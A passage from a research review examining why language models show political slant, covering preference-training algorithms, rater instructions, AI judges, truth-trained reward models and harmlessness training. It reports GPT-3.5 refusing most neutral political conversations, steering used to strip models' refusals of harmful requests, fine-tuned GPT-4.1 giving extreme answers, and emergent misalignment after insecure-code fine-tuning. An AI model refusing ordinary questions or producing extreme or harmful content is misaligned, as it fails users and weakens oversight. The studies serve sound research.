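For the next stage, the researchers trained on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, using three algorithms on each: PPO, the standard one for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. They conclude that preference training causes minimal or no change in stance, but their own figures for UltraFeedback show a larger change.

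| Topic | PPO: support / oppose | DPO: support / oppose | SimPO: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / +1 | +7 / +6 | +11 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / 0 | +2 / +10 | +18 / −1 |
| Climate action | +20 / −1 | +1 / +10 | +27 / −3 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, nearly twice as much as Alpaca raised Llama's support for immigration during SFT. "Minimal" accurately describes the abortion results under PPO, but not this increase.

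These shifts still provide little support for the rater explanation, because a language model, not a human, rated the answers in UltraFeedback. The direction of the shift also depended on the algorithm. Support for immigration and climate action grew much more than opposition with PPO and SimPO, but opposition grew more than support with DPO, which used the same comparisons. A political preference in the ratings should have shifted all three in the same direction.

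Anthropic's data did come from human raters, so it would be a better place to look for their politics. Bhatia and colleagues show the results for abortion, where stances stayed almost the same under all three algorithms. This may be because most preferred and rejected answers differed little in stance. But if only 5% of pairs differed in stance and raters preferred the liberal answer in nearly all of them, those pairs could still train the reward model to prefer liberal answers.

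#### Pairs that differ only in stance

To make their artificial pairs, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. With DPO, Llama 3B's support for abortion rose by 84 points when the training favoured supporting answers, and its opposition rose by 90 points when the training favoured opposing ones.

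PPO shifted no stance by more than 14 points in the WildChat-trained versions of Llama 3B and Qwen 4B. The researchers attribute this to the penalty. But according to the formula, a penalty of 0.05 is weak, and pairs this one-sided should have shifted the models' stances almost completely. In another of the trained models, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 54 points.

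Some of the difference between algorithms may come from the training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was one twentieth as large for PPO and SimPO as for DPO. Llama 3B's support for abortion, immigration and climate action was still approaching its highest point in the last tenth of SimPO training. SimPO might have moved the model's stances further with a longer run or larger adjustments.

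### Is it only a habit of agreeing?

Alpaca's 67% support could reflect agreeableness more than politics. Bhatia and colleagues connect this result to earlier findings that machine-written training answers tend to be too agreeable. On most of their topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action and LGBTQ+ rights, support is the left-wing position. A model that learned to approve of whatever a question mentioned would therefore look left-wing on this test, even if nobody involved in its training had any political preference.

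The death penalty distinguishes the two readings, because opposing it is the left-wing position. An agreeable model should be easier to train towards supporting the death penalty than towards opposing it. The reverse should be true of a left-leaning model. The study doesn't include this comparison, but it can be made from the DPO results on the artificial pairs. The table shows how far each stance rose when training favoured it.

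| Topic | Llama 3B, left-wing stance | Llama 3B, right-wing stance | Qwen 4B, left-wing stance | Qwen 4B, right-wing stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +84 | +90 | +85 | +62 |
| Immigration | +53 | +46 | +56 | +16 |
| Climate action | +44 | +57 | +37 | +8 |
| Progressive economic and social policies | +77 | +63 | +75 | +23 |
| Death penalty | +81 | +30 | +50 | +16 |

On the death penalty, both models moved about three times as far towards opposition as towards support. Qwen moved further left than right on every topic in the table, whether moving left meant agreeing or disagreeing. Llama's shifts were more even, partly because its support for climate action was already high and had less room to rise. These results suggest that the models already leaned left before preference training, and that this lean made left-wing answers easier to reinforce. They don't fit a simple habit of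 saying yes.

There are two reasons for caution. The Qwen model that wrote the pairs may have argued less convincingly for executions than against them. Both models had also trained on WildChat, so the comparison doesn't rule out that models trained on Alpaca have a strong habit of agreeing, which could account for a large part of their apparent slant.

### Raters or their instructions?

Raters follow a company's instructions when they judge answers, and the evidence from InstructGPT suggests that those instructions matter more than the raters' individual tastes. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as their contractors', because they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

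InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The instructions could also affect political answers. Under the version used for the final evaluations, a good reply to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" has to correct the premise, whatever the rater thinks of Clinton. The same instructions rule out denigrating members of certain groups. A conservative rater who wanted to keep the job would presumably apply both rules.

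Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much their reward models depended on particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. That could be a shared reading of the instructions, but the test can't rule out a political lean shared by all the groups. Few of the prompts were political, either.

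Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat and found that GPT-3.5 refused to answer in 62% of them and gave a balanced answer in 38%. This hints that the refusals came from company policy, because a company worried about controversy would have more reason to teach a model to stay out of politics than raters who favoured their own party. Other developers who train on WildChat may be copying OpenAI's policy on sensitive topics without having chosen it.

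But instructions can't decide everything. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters to judges who have to apply broad principles that conflict. Their example is a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One principle favours accurate medical information, another a referral to a doctor, and a third reassurance, so the best answer depends on which principle the rater puts first. In Anthropic's data and a second safety dataset, they found that raters had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Raters' politics could influence how they use it, for instance when one answer is more candid and the other is kinder to a minority group.

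An experiment could separate the influence of the raters from that of their instructions by giving liberal and conservative raters the same instructions, then giving one group different ones. Ali and colleagues did something close to the first step. They gave everyone in their study the same definitions and found only a modest effect. Ouyang and colleagues say that the effect of different instructions needs more study. If instructions matter most, hiring more conservative raters would do little about the slant, and it would make more sense to examine the company's definitions of helpful, harmless and honest.

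### When a model does the rating

Human raters are expensive, and companies increasingly use language models in their place. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. According to Anthropic's description, which Buyl and colleagues quote, the model uses one principle for each judgement and uses each principle many times during training. Chalkidis finds that companies increasingly rely on machine-generated feedback, although their documents rarely explain which aim should take priority when the aims conflict.

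This weakens the explanation based on raters' politics, because the people still involved write the principles and choose the judge. They could still pass on a political preference, but through a few general decisions instead of thousands of separate comparisons. The judge also has its own preferences, some of which can come from its pretraining, as Christian and colleagues found with reward models.

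An AI judge could also produce a larger slant than a pool of human raters with similar views. In the worked example, the 40% of raters on the right cancelled most of the preference of the 60% on the left, leaving a reward gap of 0.16. A single AI judge that behaved like one of the left-leaning raters would choose the left answer 70% of the time, with no right-leaning raters to offset it. The gap would be ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, about five times as large. With β at 2, the tuned model would give the left answer 84% of the time instead of 58%.

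AI judges don't always choose what people would have chosen, either. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human comparisons can closely match how people prioritise conflicting principles, but off-the-shelf versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from the human raters. Even when a reward model matched people's priorities, RLHF didn't necessarily pass them on to the assistant.

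An AI judge is easier to examine than the people it replaces. Nobody can now establish how the InstructGPT contractors would have voted, but a researcher can write two equally good answers for opposite sides of each of several hundred issues and measure the difference in the rewards the AI judge gives them.

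## Does training for truthfulness produce a slant without any political data?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models in much the same way. They then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using data with almost no political content, and the new models usually preferred left-leaning political statements too. Ordinary preference data can reward honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness together, so this experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of honesty. However, the lean was small, and it was not largest on climate change, where science supports the left most clearly. Much of the lean may have come from the text the models had already learned from.

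### Scoring matched political statements

To measure slant, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. One pair contrasts making paid family leave mandatory with leaving the decision to employers. They say they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two statements similar in style and length, although the prompt they print doesn't include that instruction. A reward model leans left on this test if it scores the left-leaning statements higher on average.

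They first tested three public reward models, from OpenAssistant, RAFT and UltraRM, that were trained on ordinary preference data. All three leaned left, and the larger models leaned more strongly. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found a different pattern in seven public reward models, including UltraRM. Elle converted their scores for answers to Pew survey questions into probabilities and compared these with the opinions of demographic groups. The models best matched people in the American South with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme ideologies relatively poorly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the left lean, because a reward model that gives all the answers similar scores will best match whichever groups are most evenly divided, as the base models did in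 the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

### Training on facts alone

For the main experiment, the researchers turned each of four datasets into pairs of statements, one true and one false, and trained Pythia base models to score the true one higher.

| Dataset | Content | Example of a true statement | Example of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models into false answers | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows you your reflection | It summons Bloody Mary |
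| FEVER | Facts from Wikipedia about people and things | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports |
| SciQ | Science questions | The ozone layer protects the earth from UV radiation | It protects the earth from pollution |
| Generated facts | Obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

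They trained models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on each dataset, five times each with different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning political statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The count of 11 out of 12 is less conclusive than it sounds, because all the combinations used the same political statements and all three models learned from the same pretraining text. A flaw in either would affect every result.

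### Which topics lean left?

Fulay and colleagues used a regression to see how the lean varied by topic. The regression estimates a baseline gap between the scores of right-leaning and left-leaning statements, called the main effect, and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the gap for that topic, which is negative when left-leaning statements scored higher.

For the public reward models, the main effect is −0.516. Adding the climate change adjustment of −0.855 gives a gap of −1.371, a strong preference for the left-leaning statements. Adding the taxation adjustment of +0.641 instead gives a gap of +0.125, a slight preference for the right-leaning ones. The table shows this calculation for eight of the 15 topics. For the truth-trained models, the main effect is −0.050.

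| Topic | Public reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Healthcare | −0.544 | +0.017 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.538 | −0.124 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

The adjustments can mislead when read alone. On the death penalty, the full gap shows that the public models clearly preferred left-leaning statements, even though their adjustment of +0.033 looks like a slight preference for the right. Only the truth-trained models preferred right-leaning statements on that topic.

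The public models leaned left on 14 of the 15 topics and the truth-trained models on 10. The truth-trained models showed their largest gap on labour unions, and climate change ranked sixth. If these models had learned to recognise accurate claims, and the left's claims were more often accurate, climate change should rank at or near the top. Much of the disagreement about unions is over how much power workers should have, which facts alone can't settle.

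Across the 15 topics, the truth-trained models scored left-leaning statements an average of only 0.04 higher than right-leaning ones. Under the tuning formula, that gap would move an assistant from 50% left-leaning answers to 52% with β at 2, or to 69% with β at 20. The public models' average gap of 0.67 would move it to 79% with β at 2. This comparison is rough because the two groups of models may spread their scores differently. Still, it gives little reason to think that rewarding truthfulness accounts for most of the lean in public reward models.

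### Hidden politics and hidden style

Fulay and colleagues searched the factual datasets for political keywords, read the matches, and found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. SciQ had 35 examples on the environment, including a question whose correct answer gives human actions as the cause of recent global warming. The researchers removed what they found before training, so these examples can't explain the lean.

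They also tested whether style could explain the slant. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a model could learn to score negation lower and appear biased against conservative positions. They trained a much simpler model on each dataset, using only words and phrases of up to three words. On the generated facts, this model leaned the same way as the Pythia models, so style may well explain those three of the 12 results. On the other datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

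This test would miss a subtler link between falsehood and restrictive statements. Of the ten falsehoods from FEVER that the paper prints as examples, seven deny or restrict something, with words such as "incapable", "refused" or "only ever", while none of the ten true statements does. A large model could learn that restrictive statements tend to be false, even when they use different words. Some of the right-leaning political statements are restrictive too. The examples include statements that abortion should be illegal, that marriage should only be between a man and a woman, and that investment in public transport should be minimised.

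The last of these points to a problem with the political statements. The left-leaning statement in that pair is that public transport should be accessible and affordable. Plenty of conservatives would accept that, but few would put their own view as bluntly as the right-leaning statement does. GPT-3.5 may have written more appealing statements for the left. When the researchers had a small Gemma model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a language model can carry its biases.

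### Associations from pretraining

The Pythia models may also have associated truth with the left before the researchers trained them for truthfulness. Fulay suggests this in *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, and adds that training on relatively impartial data could strengthen the association. The models were pretrained on the Pile, the most left-leaning of the pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined.

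The training was also very short. The generated dataset contains 2,000 pairs, and each training run used 1,600 of them. With 128 pairs per update and a single pass through the data, each run updated the model only about 13 times. That is probably enough to teach a model to use a distinction it already makes, but not to teach it much about the world. Fulay and colleagues left the source of the slant open. Christian and colleagues, whose evidence isn't about party politics, also point to pretraining.

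Pretraining could also explain why larger models lean further left. When Christian and colleagues compared finished Llama and Gemma models, the difference between the two families in preference for "Freedom" over "Love" generally grew with model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared popular models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice questionnaire, and found that the larger models leaned most strongly towards left-wing parties. A small model that barely understands two political statements has little basis for preferring either, so greater size may make an existing association easier to detect as well as strengthen it.

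The experiment most needs a control, because Kamal and colleagues found that tuning on politically neutral text can also shift a model's political scores. The same Pythia models could be trained to prefer, say, true statements about sport to true statements about cooking. If they leaned left just as often, truthfulness would not be the cause. Training them to prefer the false statements would be another useful test, since an association between truth and the left should then make them lean right.

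### What happens in complete assistants?

Fulay and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an assistant, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on an assistant since. In the closest follow-up, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned finished assistants on small sets of answers about one subject and then asked them about others.

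One of their experiments resembles truth training. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on 100 accurate answers about food safety and had GPT-4.1 rate its replies to 400 prompts on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The average fell from 0.582 to 0.550, a slight move right, towards the centre. A version fine-tuned on pseudoscientific answers showed no clear change on this measure, although it should have moved right if falsehood were associated with the right. In a separate test where the models had to pick one of two options, all the food-safety versions chose the left-leaning option less often than the original model, and the pseudoscientific version chose it least often.

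These results count against a simple rule that accurate training data push assistants to the left, but they come from one narrow subject. Gemma's training also included only answers to imitate, with no false ones to reject. The tone of the answers may have mattered more than their accuracy, since economics answers written to be politically balanced moved Gemma even further to the right (0.060).

Graham and colleagues' other experiments show why removing political examples from a dataset may not prevent a slant. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace answers in the style of a human resources consultant. The answers explained individual problems in terms of wider systems. On unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment, the model moved left by an average of 0.15, almost as much as after training on 200 left-leaning economics answers (0.17). Training on answers about musical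 taste also shifted its politics. Graham and colleagues think this happens partly because the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and applies that person's outlook to other topics.

If they are right, a dataset of science questions could have a political effect without containing any politics. A model might infer that a science teacher or an encyclopedia editor wrote the data, and adopt the opinions such people tend to express in its pretraining text. Searching the dataset for political keywords would not reveal the problem.

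### Does accuracy favour one party?

The left-leaning statements might also have scored higher because they were more accurate. Many of the pairs mix values with factual claims. In the pair on clean energy, for example, the left-leaning statement includes a prediction that investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning statement includes a claim that subsidies distort the market. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the statements were on the correct political side, but not whether their factual claims were equally well supported.

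Some evidence suggests that false claims are more common on the right, at least on American social media. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million requests on X for Grok or Perplexity to fact-check something between February and September 2025. Both assistants were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Their agreement isn't strong evidence on its own, because American readers perceived Grok, too, as left-leaning during that period. But earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people, so the assistants' slant is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

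On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while human fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. Users also chose which posts to check, and users from both parties more often chose posts by Republicans.

Even a large partisan difference in the accuracy of what people post would not make liberal policies correct. Someone who shares a false story about a union may still have a reasonable view on how much power unions should have. An honest assistant would correct the story and could still treat the policy question even-handedly. If it also started to favour unions, it would have generalised from facts to values. The truth-trained models' large gap on labour unions looks more like that kind of generalisation than like accuracy.

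Fulay and colleagues cite political science research that finds partisan differences in trust in science and in susceptibility to misinformation. These differences suggest how a model could learn that association. If people who trust scientists also write more of the left-leaning text online, a model will often encounter scientific claims and left-wing positions together. Rewarding one could then raise the score of the other, even when they have no logical connection.

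Better judgement of facts doesn't always come with the same partisan shift. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) had base and tuned models judge whether claims checked by the American site PolitiFact were true. In a secondary analysis of 552 politically neutral claims, they varied whether the person posting the claim was a "Proud Democrat" or a "Proud Republican". Tuning made two models based on Llama 3.1 70B more suspicious of the Republican than of the Democrat, by roughly 1 and 2.5 percentage points. It shifted OLMo 2 32B about 1 point in the opposite direction.

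All three models became better at telling true claims from false ones. OLMo 2 was tuned on much the same data as Tülu 3, one of the Llama models, but the two moved in opposite directions. AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that the direction depended on the base model. The effects are small, and distrusting a Republican is different from disagreeing with Republican policies, but the pattern fits the view that pretraining determines which party a model associates with the truth.

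## Does training against harm bring partisan positions with it?

A language model may associate avoiding harm with the left, just as it may associate truth with the left. On this hypothesis, people who write about preventing harm take left-wing positions more often than right-wing ones, and a model learns the association from their text. Rewarding harmless answers then also moves the model towards left-wing positions, although nobody rewarded those. Some AI researchers believe this happens, but they have said so only informally and have not presented it as a finding.

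The hypothesis is that political slant is a side effect of training against harm. The correlation between harmlessness and left-leaning positions matters if training on examples about poisons, scams and insults also moves the model's answers about rent control to the left. If a company told its raters to mark down arguments for deportation, it would be rewarding a political position directly, and the correlation wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

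### A reward model that scores only caring language

Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 based only on how much caring language they contain. An argument that no family should have to choose between food and medicine scores high. An argument that price controls reduce the supply of new drugs scores low, even if its author is just as worried about patients. If left-leaning answers average 0.3 and right-leaning answers average 0.1, left-leaning answers receive 0.2 more reward on average, even though the reward model was trained without party labels.

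The table applies the tuning formula to a model that starts out giving left- and right-leaning answers equally often. For simplicity, it treats every answer as average for its side.

| Issue | Left answers' score | Right answers' score | Reward gap | Left answers at β = 2 | At β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left uses more caring language | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 60% | 98% |
| Both sides use it equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
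| The right uses more caring language | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 40% | 2% |

If caring language is the whole cause, the lean should disappear when someone rewrites both sides' arguments to sound equally caring, and reverse on issues where conservatives talk more about harm. A case for longer prison sentences, for example, can focus on the victims of crime, and a case against abortion can focus on the unborn child.

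Existing results don't settle either prediction. Some of the left-leaning statements that Fulay and colleagues used to test reward models were worded more warmly than the right-leaning ones. OLMo 2's example answers still leaned left on law and order, though far less than on minority rights.

Harmlessness training could also affect a model's politics in a way the toy example leaves out. If a fine-tuned model adopts the outlook of an imagined author, as Graham and colleagues suggest, training on careful, considerate answers might give it the politics it associates with careful, considerate people. Rewriting the arguments to sound equally caring would not remove this lean, and the lean might not reverse on crime or abortion, because the model would have acquired a set of opinions, not just a preference for certain words.

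### Do liberals care more about harm?

The usual evidence that avoiding harm is a left-wing value comes from moral foundations theory. The theory describes five foundations: care (dislike of others' pain), fairness (justice and rights), loyalty (patriotism and sacrifice for the group), authority (respect for leaders and traditions) and purity (self-discipline and disgust at contamination). In 2009, the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek compared how much weight liberals and conservatives gave to each. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises their finding that liberals rely heavily on care, with additional support from fairness, while conservatives weigh all five about equally.

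Conservatives in this research care about harm too, but they weigh it against more things than liberals do. Training a model to avoid harm therefore teaches it something both sides value. It makes the model resemble a liberal only if care gains weight relative to loyalty, authority and purity, which could happen just because those values seldom come up in the training examples.

The toy example depends more on what people write than on what they value, and the evidence about what they write is weaker. The 2009 research also compared the moral words in liberal and conservative sermons. In 2020, the psychologist Jeremy Frimer repeated the comparison on much larger collections of religious and political text. Most of the differences nearly vanished, and the two sides used words about harm about equally often. Counting words is crude, since "protect" can refer to refugees or to borders. Still,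 if the left used three times as much caring language as the right, a word count would probably have shown it.

Some psychologists reject the division into foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the main rival theory, from Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, which holds that moral judgements of every kind are based largely on perceived harm. On this view, someone who wants to ban a drug and someone who wants to legalise it are both trying to prevent harm, but they disagree about who is being harmed. Harm avoidance would then not be partisan in itself. The political effect of harmlessness training would depend on which harms the developer included in the examples, and examples that covered hate speech but not, say, crime or family breakdown would favour the left.

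Fairness is ambiguous as well. Yu and colleagues note that recent versions of the theory split it into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. Conservatives can appeal to proportionality to argue against redistribution, so rewarding a model for "fairness" could push it left or right.

### Seven assistants that put care first

Neuman and colleagues asked seven assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rank the five foundations by importance in their own ethical reasoning. All seven put care first and fairness second. They differed on the rest, with four ranking purity third and three ranking it last. The paper's title, "Amazing, they all lean left", is Haidt's reply when the researchers emailed him their early results.

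The ranking is weaker evidence of a left lean than Haidt's reply suggests. If conservatives value all five foundations about equally, many of them could also put care first when forced to choose. The order of care and fairness also doesn't explain the political differences between the models. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini all ranked these two values at the top in the same order, but on the same researchers' twelve political scales, ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left and Gemini showed no measurable lean.

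The rankings are also self-reports, and the models' training data probably included a good deal about what AI assistants are supposed to value. Gemini's answer described care as "a core directive in my programming". Neuman and colleagues suggest safety tuning as one of four causes, alongside the training text, human raters and the liberal leanings of academic ethics. They reason that care and fairness are the values least likely to provoke a backlash, so a company that wants to avoid controversy will end up with a model whose answers invoke them. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without safety data.

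The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested allow another rough check. The Gemma group's stronger preference for caring words reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the models were responding to the words' meaning. The order did not reverse for words about authority, loyalty or purity, so those rankings may reflect something other than values, such as how common the words are.

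American readers rated Google's assistants the least slanted, although one might expect them to be among the most slanted if a stronger preference for care made a model more left-wing. The comparison is loose, because Google doesn't disclose which reward models it uses for Gemini, and it may also train Gemini for balance.

### What models expect a caring person to believe

The hypothesis holds only if models have learned to link care with left-wing positions, and they have, at least on questionnaires. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a filled-in moral questionnaire, told them it described their own moral outlook, and then had them take the Political Compass Test. The questionnaire's answers either endorsed or rejected a given value. The table shows the average difference in test scores between these two versions, on axes that run from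 −10 to +10.

| Value endorsed instead of rejected | Economic shift (negative = left) | Social shift (negative = libertarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 |

At least 10 of the 12 models moved left economically when they endorsed care. The results were similar when Yuan and colleagues asked the models to predict how another person with those values would answer, so the models may be relying on a general idea of what caring people believe.

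These shifts are much larger than any that harmlessness training is likely to cause, because the comparison includes models told to be callous. Developers don't start with a model that disagrees with statements about compassion and train it to agree. Most of the models were already on the economic left without any moral instructions, so much of the 5.76 points could come from how far right they move when told to be callous.

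Utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise overall benefit, moved 11 of the 12 models to the economic right, which complicates the idea that prosocial values lead to left-wing positions. The questionnaire used dilemmas based on historical events, and utilitarian answers to dilemmas often involve accepting harm to a few people for the sake of many. A developer who defined harmlessness as producing the best overall outcome might therefore get a different political side effect from one who defined it as never hurting anyone.

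Prompts that stress a value can also change behaviour in unexpected ways. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, models told to put avoiding harm first gave 39% less when asked to donate than models told to put loyalty first, so prompting a model to avoid harm evidently isn't the same as prompting it to be generous.

#### The link inside the model

Yu and colleagues looked for the five moral foundations in the internal activity of seven base models and their tuned versions. For each foundation, they averaged a model's hidden states over short scenarios about it, such as someone being cruel, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result is a direction, like the partisan direction that Tam found in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions distinguished moral from non-moral Reddit posts for all five foundations in all seven base models, so the models had learned these distinctions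 before any harmlessness training.

Pushing a model's hidden states along one of these directions changed its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the push. It also changed the model's answer to a question about political ideology, consistent with research on humans that associates loyalty, authority and purity with conservatism. Moral values and political identity are therefore connected inside these models, and changing one can change the other. But a single question about ideology is weak evidence of a model's positions on policies.

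Tuning made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, purity more distinct in Mistral 7B, and all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B. If training against harm reliably raised the importance of care, the pattern would probably be more uniform. But distinctness isn't the same as importance, because a model can represent care very clearly and give it little weight.

#### Opinions that come in bundles

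Models' political opinions are also linked, so training a model on one topic can shift its answers on others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 partisan answers on one topic and tested them on five others. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. As few as 100 examples shifted the models' answers across topics, and the effect persisted when partisan answers made up only 2% of the training data. GPT-4 wrote the training answers and judged the results, but its labels largely agreed with those of human annotators and two other models.

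If this is right, a harmlessness dataset could affect a model's views on taxes without containing any examples about taxes. It could move the model left on race or gender, where many examples concern demeaning speech, and the model's other opinions could follow. That would also make the prediction about crime and abortion less clear, because caring language might favour the right on those issues while the general shift favoured the left.

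*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) provides similar evidence. It prompted models to adopt particular combinations of views. In 13 of 14 comparisons, they adopted familiar combinations, such as left-wing economics with social progress, more readily than unfamiliar ones, such as left-wing economics with tradition. But the quiz used to score the models may have caused this pattern, since a single question can count towards both the economic and social scales.

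### Does making a model less harmful move it left?

None of this shows that harmlessness training causes a political lean. The obvious test is to train a model only on harmlessness data and measure its politics before and after, but no published study seems to have done this. Bhatia and colleagues came fairly close when they trained models on Anthropic's comparisons, which mix helpfulness with harmlessness, and saw almost no change in the models' stance on abortion.

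In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) changed models' safety behaviour without training them. They used steering, which adds or removes a direction in a model's hidden states while it answers. Using five versions of the technique on three small models, they tried to reduce social bias and invented or unsupported claims, and to remove the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. They then checked for side effects, including on the political statement pairs that Fulay and colleagues wrote.

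Siu and colleagues report no consistent link between harmlessness and left-wing views. If the two went together, steering against social bias should move models left, and removing refusals should move them right. Instead, political views shifted in both directions, depending on the model. In the clearest example, which involves honesty, steering that made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B contradict their source material less often moved Gemma left and Llama right. Across all attempts to reduce false or unsupported claims, the political shifts ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left.

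This is evidence against a strong, universal link, but it is a weak test of harmlessness specifically. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap between the models' scores and a perfect score, partly because the models were already doing well. A small reduction in bias might have only a small effect on the models' politics. Steering also changes other things in the model, so a political shift that follows it may be unrelated to the behaviour the researchers wanted to change.

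Safety training may be too shallow to give a model partisan positions. Tam cites research in which it changed only the first few words or word fragments of a model's output. Learning mainly to begin some replies with a refusal is unlikely to change a model's answers about the minimum wage. This might apply less to training that rewards a considerate tone throughout an answer.

#### Kind answers and safe answers

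Two of the datasets that Graham and colleagues made allow a rough comparison between caring language and harm prevention. The human resources answers that moved GPT-4.1 to the left both sided with the affected employee and blamed wider systems. The food safety answers that moved Gemma 3 12B slightly to the right also served to prevent harm, but they told people how to avoid poisoning themselves in a dry, informational style.

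Both results could be explained if sympathy and talk of systemic causes have left-wing associations and harm prevention does not. But the experiments used different models, and the human resources answers dealt with workplace diversity and discrimination, which are themselves political topics. Style did matter within a single experiment. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their partisan economics answers in ChatGPT's usual tone, with the same content, the political shifts on other topics became weaker. An ordinary assistant's tone seems to reduce the spread of political views, at least in GPT-4.1, and most harmlessness data is written in that tone.

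### Does partisan training make a model more harmful?

If a model associates harmlessness with left-wing views, training it on right-wing answers should also make it more harmful, and training it on left-wing answers should make it safer. Graham and colleagues tested their versions of GPT-4.1 on 85 prompts about hard-right views and 85 about hard-left views, and used GPT-4.1 to score how extreme each reply was on a scale from 0 to 1.

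| Training data | Extremity on hard-right prompts | Extremity on hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Training on left-leaning economics made the model more extreme on both sets. Its average score across the two rose from 0.10 to 0.27, close to the right-leaning model's 0.295. The left-leaning model generated an argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. When asked simply what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning model gave an answer that attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences.

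The pseudoscience version comes closest to a model trained to be harmful, since its answers gave people dangerous advice about food. It became about equally extreme in both directions. If the model associated harmfulness with the right, its hard-right score should have risen much more.

However, many of these prompts pushed the model towards an extreme answer, and earlier studies found that almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Some of the increase may therefore be unrelated to the political content of the data. A fairer comparison would include a version trained on politically neutral answers of the same length and style.

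### Can narrow training change a model's whole character?

Training a model on poisons and scams could conceivably affect its politics, since fine-tuning has had stranger effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it in other models with bad advice and even with harmless data.

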